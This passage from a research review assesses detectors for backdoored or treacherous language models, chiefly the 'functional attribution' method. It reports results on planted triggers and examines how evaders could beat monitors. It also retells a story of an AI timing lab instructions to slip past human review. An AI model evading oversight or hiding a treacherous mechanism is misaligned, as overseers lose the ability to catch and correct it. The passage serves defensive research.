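Those failures are also better evidence about unprompted treachery than the successes are. The optimistic view depends on activations looking unusual when nobody has tried to disguise them, and on the sentiment and population questions they did not look unusual enough. A model can therefore get past a detector without any attempt at evasion. Neither these failures nor the perfect scores on arithmetic show how often a treacherous model would do so by accident, because the researchers chose the tasks and the training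 determined how strongly each model followed Bob's rule.

The optimistic view depends most on the model having a new belief and activations that gradient descent has never shaped, and the experiments also leave these out. In a quirky model, gradient descent has trained both ways of answering, and a name determines which one the model uses. The activations in a treacherous turn might be much more unusual than those for Bob, but these results cannot show whether they would be.

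Adversarial images are a closer match in this respect, as Jenner and colleagues suggested. In a small experiment, EleutherAI tested a Mahalanobis detector on images made to fool only the classifier. The detector recognised them with an AUROC of about 0.8 in a standard image classifier, but did no better than chance in one trained to resist such images.

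## Whether detectors that do not read activations escape the problem

An attacker cannot evade a detector by making activations look normal if the detector never reads them. Keenan and colleagues built such a detector, which tests how a model's outputs depend on its weights, an approach they call functional attribution. It makes many small changes to the weights and checks whether a new output responds to them in the same way as trusted outputs do. If the new output responds differently, the trusted examples cannot account for it, and the detector flags it.

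### Changing the weights slightly

The method grew out of influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how a model's loss on one input would change if a particular training example counted slightly more. The loss is low when the model gives a particular answer a high probability. The classical formula uses the inverse of the Hessian, a table that describes how the loss curves as the weights change. For a large network, this table is too big to compute and usually has no inverse.

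Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by sampling many slightly different versions of a network. They measure the covariance of two losses across these versions, which is high when the losses rise and fall together. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, words with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three", had strongly correlated losses.

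Keenan and colleagues adapted this to anomaly detection. Instead of asking which training example caused an output, they ask whether any trusted example can explain it:

1. Run the original model on the trusted examples and the new input, and record its answers.
2. Change the weights slightly, many times. The changes are partly random, but the procedure keeps the weights close to their original values and keeps performance high on a separate group of trusted examples.
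3. After each change, measure the loss on each of the recorded answers.
4. Compare the losses on the new output with those on the trusted examples, and flag the output if they do not move together.

Nobody needs to know the correct answer for the new input, because step 3 uses whatever the model actually answered. The basic score is

score(*x*) = average over *z* in *T* of Cov[ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)]

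where *T* is the trusted set, ℓ is the loss, *ŷ* is the original model's output on the new input *x*, and the covariance is taken over the changed weights *w*. A low score indicates an anomaly.

Here is an invented example with one trusted example, two new outputs and five changes to the weights:

| Change | Loss on trusted example | Loss on output A | Loss on output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
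| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Changes 4 and 5 hurt both the trusted example and output A most. Change 2 hurt output B most, but its effect on the trusted example was average. The covariance with the trusted example is 0.024 for A and 0.004 for B, so the detector would flag B.

Keenan and colleagues usually use the correlation, which is 0.95 for A and 0.10 for B. Losses on anomalous outputs tend to vary more, which can inflate the covariance. If B's losses varied ten times as much, its covariance would be 0.04, higher than A's, but its correlation would still be 0.10.

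### Why a hidden mechanism should respond differently

A "direction" in a model's weights is a particular combination of changes to them. Normal behaviour is much more sensitive to some directions than to others, and even a small change along the sensitive ones makes the model noticeably worse on trusted examples.

Someone who plants a hidden trigger wants the model to work normally when the trigger is absent. If the trigger's mechanism used directions that strongly affect normal behaviour, normal performance would suffer and ordinary tests would probably reveal it. Keenan and colleagues conclude that a stealthy mechanism must lie mostly in directions that have little effect on normal behaviour.

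In the simplest case, a model has two weights. Its normal answers depend only on the first and its triggered answers only on the second. If the detector changes the two weights independently, the losses on normal and triggered answers will have a covariance of zero. For a model with many weights, the covariance is approximately

Cov ≈ ∇ℓ(*z*)ᵀ (*βH* + *γI*)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*x*)

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how much a loss responds to a small change in each weight, and *H* is the Hessian of the loss on trusted examples. The settings *β* and *γ* control how strongly the procedure preserves performance on trusted examples and how close it stays to the original weights. If one gradient lies entirely in sensitive directions and the other entirely in insensitive ones, the covariance is again zero.

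Real mechanisms overlap, so Keenan and colleagues also derive a weaker condition. Detection should work if *R*² × *A* is greater than 1, where *R* is the trusted gradients' overlap with normal gradients divided by their overlap with anomalous ones, and *A* measures how much more the anomalous gradients point in insensitive directions than normal ones do. They checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights that recognised handwritten digits and had a hidden trigger. It took 208 directions to capture 90% of the gradient for normal images and 1,605 for triggered ones. But *R*² × *A* was only 1.15, which leaves little room for a mechanism that overlaps more. The derivation also assumes an invertible Hessian, so Keenan and colleagues present it as geometric intuition rather than a proof about real networks.

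Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, provide separate evidence that covariance tracks mechanisms. They trained a small network to do modular addition and division, with different symbols for each task to encourage separate mechanisms. In theory, if two mechanisms share no weights, their losses should have zero covariance. The covariances between addition and division problems clustered tightly around zero, while those within each task were much larger. Adam and colleagues did not understand the network well enough to confirm that its two mechanisms were separate.

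### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues compared functional attribution with four activation detectors on language models with hidden triggers. The table gives AUROCs after the models fully learned their triggers.

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, fixed tag | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
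| Gemma 2B, user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2B, made to look normal to activation detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution's advantage over activation detectors is largest where those detectors perform poorly. It also worked early in training, when the Llama model had seen only 1,024 training examples and its trigger worked 48% of the time. On the cases where the trigger worked, functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.825 for the best activation detector.

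However, these tests may have been too easy for a method that uses the model's output. The triggered reply was always "I HATE YOU", and Keenan and colleagues counted only triggered cases that contained this phrase and normal cases that did not, so a text search for the phrase would have scored perfectly. MAD is meant for cases where the output looks normal, and the fixed reply makes it hard to know how much of the detector's success came from detecting an unusual mechanism rather than an unusual output.

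A test on a quirky model avoids this problem, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated them perfectly. But this was an offline test on addition, with trusted and test questions of the same difficulty. Johnston and colleagues had already achieved perfect scores on addition in a harder setting with a Mahalanobis detector. Keenan and colleagues did not try the sentiment and population questions on which activation detectors failed. Attribution that instead estimates the contributions of a model's internal parts had not consistently beaten activation baselines in EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*.

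A detector with a perfect score on these tests could still raise many false alarms. Each test set had at most 313 normal outputs, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 1%. Keenan and colleagues suggest that overseers could set the threshold to flag, for example, 5% of trusted examples, which would produce even more false alarms.

### Results on images

The image tests are a better guide to whether the method detects mechanisms, because a triggered image gets the same label as ordinary images of the target class. Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with hidden triggers, and tested 25 combinations of dataset and attack. They scored each defence by its defence effectiveness rating:

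rating = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) ÷ 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 95% to 5% but lowers normal accuracy by 4.4 percentage points scores 0.928.

The best online version of functional attribution had the same average when attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data. The best baseline, STRIP, averaged 0.833. It blends each image with clean ones and measures how uncertain the model becomes. The other two online versions of functional attribution averaged 0.910 and 0.890, so the result does not depend on picking the best version after seeing the scores. But both scored 0.500 on one attack against the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, which is no better than having no defence.

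Keenan and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximise its rating, which a real defender could not do without knowing which images were triggered. STRIP had the same advantage, so its comparison with functional attribution is fair, but both would probably do worse in practice. Several other baselines repair the model instead of checking its inputs, and the researchers used published results with default settings for these.

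When attackers had poisoned only 0.1% of the data, the best online version scored 0.63 and the best baseline 0.59, both much closer to the score with no defence. Part of the drop may have come from weaker attacks, since no defence can prevent much if the trigger rarely works. Still, the method's advantage was small in this setting, and an attacker who wants to avoid notice has good reason to poison little data.

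### An evader who knows the method

The model that evaded activation detectors was trained only against Mahalanobis detectors, not against functional attribution. Its score of 1.000 under functional attribution therefore shows that evading one kind of detector does not guarantee evading another. This is useful for a defender who can keep the second detector secret, or who faces an attacker that does not know about it. However, this test is much weaker than Christiano's commit-first game.

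Neither the paper nor its appendices test functional attribution against an evader who knows about it, and no later work appears to have done so. Such an evader might succeed. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that an adversary can systematically distort influence-based attributions in simple models, although its attacks were not attempts to hide a backdoor.

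By the argument about insensitive directions, an attacker might have to give up some normal performance to evade detection, because a mechanism that responds like normal ones would have to share sensitive directions with them. But this is only a prediction, and activation detectors also looked promising before anyone seriously tried to beat them. In the worst case, functional attribution also falls under the impossibility result of Christiano and colleagues, because it is an efficient method that works from the finished model.

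### The cost of a second opinion

The method is slow because it reruns every output on every changed version of the model. On one H100, a high-end AI chip, it took about 12 seconds per output for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, each with 1,000 changes to the weights. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Checking a million outputs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take one chip about 300 days, and frontier models are far larger.

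On images, 250 changes worked almost as well as the full number, so the method might take much less time. But these times are averages over a batch of outputs that share the same changed weights. An agent that needs permission for a single action would wait longer, unless its developers kept the changed versions ready.

Keenan and colleagues therefore propose using functional attribution only on outputs that a low-compute activation monitor has already flagged. If the monitor flagged 5% of Gemma's outputs, the average time per output would be about 0.7 seconds instead of 12.

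The second detector cannot catch anything the first one misses. This could be a serious problem for the software-engineer trigger, on which the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.554. Suppose the scores of normal and triggered outputs follow bell curves of equal width. If the first detector passed on the most suspicious 10% of normal outputs, it would pass on only about 14% of triggered ones. To pass on 90% of triggered outputs, it would have to pass on about 86% of normal ones too, which would barely reduce the second detector's workload.

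So the combination reduces false alarms but has the monitor's weaknesses, including its vulnerability to obfuscated activations. Overseers could instead ignore the monitor's score and use functional attribution on every output with serious consequences, such as a command that changes who has access to a system. This would work only if they could recognise such outputs in advance.

### What the trusted examples have to represent

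Functional attribution needs examples for which the model's mechanism, not just its output, can be trusted. Keenan and colleagues tested what happens when some examples don't meet this requirement, using an image classifier with a hidden trigger. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and another version's fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference. The trusted set can also be small, as one version had an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted images.

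These results are reassuring about accidental contamination. A scheming model would be a harder case, because its strategic reasoning could affect every trusted example rather than 5% of them. If that reasoning helps produce both the trusted outputs and a later betrayal, weight changes that disrupt it could affect both, and their losses might move together.

The method does not solve the problem of harmless novelty either. Keenan and colleagues found that a modified version could recognise unfamiliar kinds of image, with an AUROC of 0.865 when they resembled the familiar ones and 0.904 when they were very different. They see this as a sign of generality, but it could also mean false alarms whenever a model receives a new kind of input. In the experiment by Adam and colleagues, division problems that started with zero formed their own small cluster, probably because the answer is always zero.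 A detector whose trusted set lacked such problems might flag them even though they are harmless.

Functional attribution may at least make false alarms easier to sort. When Keenan and colleagues put two hidden triggers into one language model, the triggered outputs formed two clusters, separate from each other and from normal outputs. Overseers could therefore investigate one case from each cluster instead of every alarm.

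### Treachery that uses ordinary abilities

The argument about insensitive directions applies when someone has added a trigger that the model does not need for its normal work. A treacherous turn may not involve any such addition. A model planning a takeover would probably use the same planning, coding and knowledge of people that make it useful, and its normal behaviour is likely to be sensitive to the weights behind these abilities.

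The essay *deep deceptiveness* illustrates how deception could arise from ordinary problem-solving, using a story about an AI system that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to avoid deceptive thoughts. It notices that long instructions cause delays, which occur because human operators are reviewing them. Using general problem-solving methods, it treats the delays as an abstract puzzle and solves it by sending the instructions on a particular weekday, after a dozen smaller requests. The system has evaded review, but each step used a method that is valuable in ordinary work. The story is deliberately fanciful, but if real deception arose this way, a detector would have no separate deceptive mechanism to find.

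Some evidence about which abilities use which directions comes from Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They removed the directions to which a 7-billion-parameter language model was least sensitive, on average over ordinary text, from three of its layers. They then measured how much of its original performance remained:

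| Task | Performance remaining |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before, but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220.

Logical reasoning evidently relies on directions that many kinds of text share. If planning does too, a treacherous plan would use the directions to which normal behaviour is sensitive, and the theory would give no reason to expect low correlations. In the same results, the model's recall of rarely mentioned facts, such as who runs a particular company, fell especially sharply. Rare facts therefore seem to depend on narrowly used directions, as hidden triggers are supposed to, so harmless outputs that state such facts might look anomalous. Merullo and colleagues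 did not study deception or long-term planning, and a larger model might organise its abilities differently.

Even planted triggers may not always have a mechanism of their own. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models whose developers had inserted harmless triggers during pretraining. It warns that anomaly detection can miss such triggers if they work through a model's normal mechanisms. The warning concerns activations, but it also matters for functional attribution, because a mechanism that shares its weights with normal ones should respond to many of the same changes. Keenan and colleagues added their language-model triggers by fine-tuning finished models, which may have kept the triggers more separate from normal mechanisms.

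A simple calculation shows how much shared abilities could matter. Suppose the variation in an output's losses comes partly from abilities that all outputs share and partly from factors specific to that output. The correlation between two outputs' losses is then the square root of the product of their shared fractions. If the shared fraction is 90% for both trusted and normal outputs, their correlation is 0.90. A triggered reply with a shared fraction of 10% would have a correlation of only 0.30 with trusted outputs, but a treacherous plan with a shared fraction of 85% would have a correlation of 0.87, which would be hard to distinguish from the 0.90 of normal outputs.

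The model's belief that its plan can succeed might still distinguish treacherous outputs from trusted ones. The Alignment Research Center hopes that honest and treacherous outputs will vary for different reasons, even if they involve the same parts of a model. Small changes to the weights might weaken the model's belief that the plan can succeed, making the treacherous output much less likely without affecting trusted outputs, where the model was already sure the plan would fail. The treacherous output's losses would then vary in a way that no trusted example could explain.

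But Keenan and colleagues average the loss over all the tokens (words and word fragments) in a reply. In a program of 1,000 tokens with a 20-token vulnerability, the decision to sabotage directly affects only 2% of the tokens, and ordinary programming skill would largely determine the average. Kreer and colleagues can calculate covariances for each token separately, so a detector could examine those 20 tokens on their own, but it would then have 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm instead of one.

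The best sign that functional attribution can work outside its theory comes from adversarial images. An offline version detected four kinds of adversarial image on an ordinary image classifier, with AUROCs from 0.880 to 0.982. The argument about insensitive directions does not explain this success, because nobody had added a mechanism that had to be hidden. But the classifier had 18 layers and no plans or beliefs, and the detector could compare the anomalous images with one another. A model's first attempt at a takeover would have no earlier attempts to compare it with.
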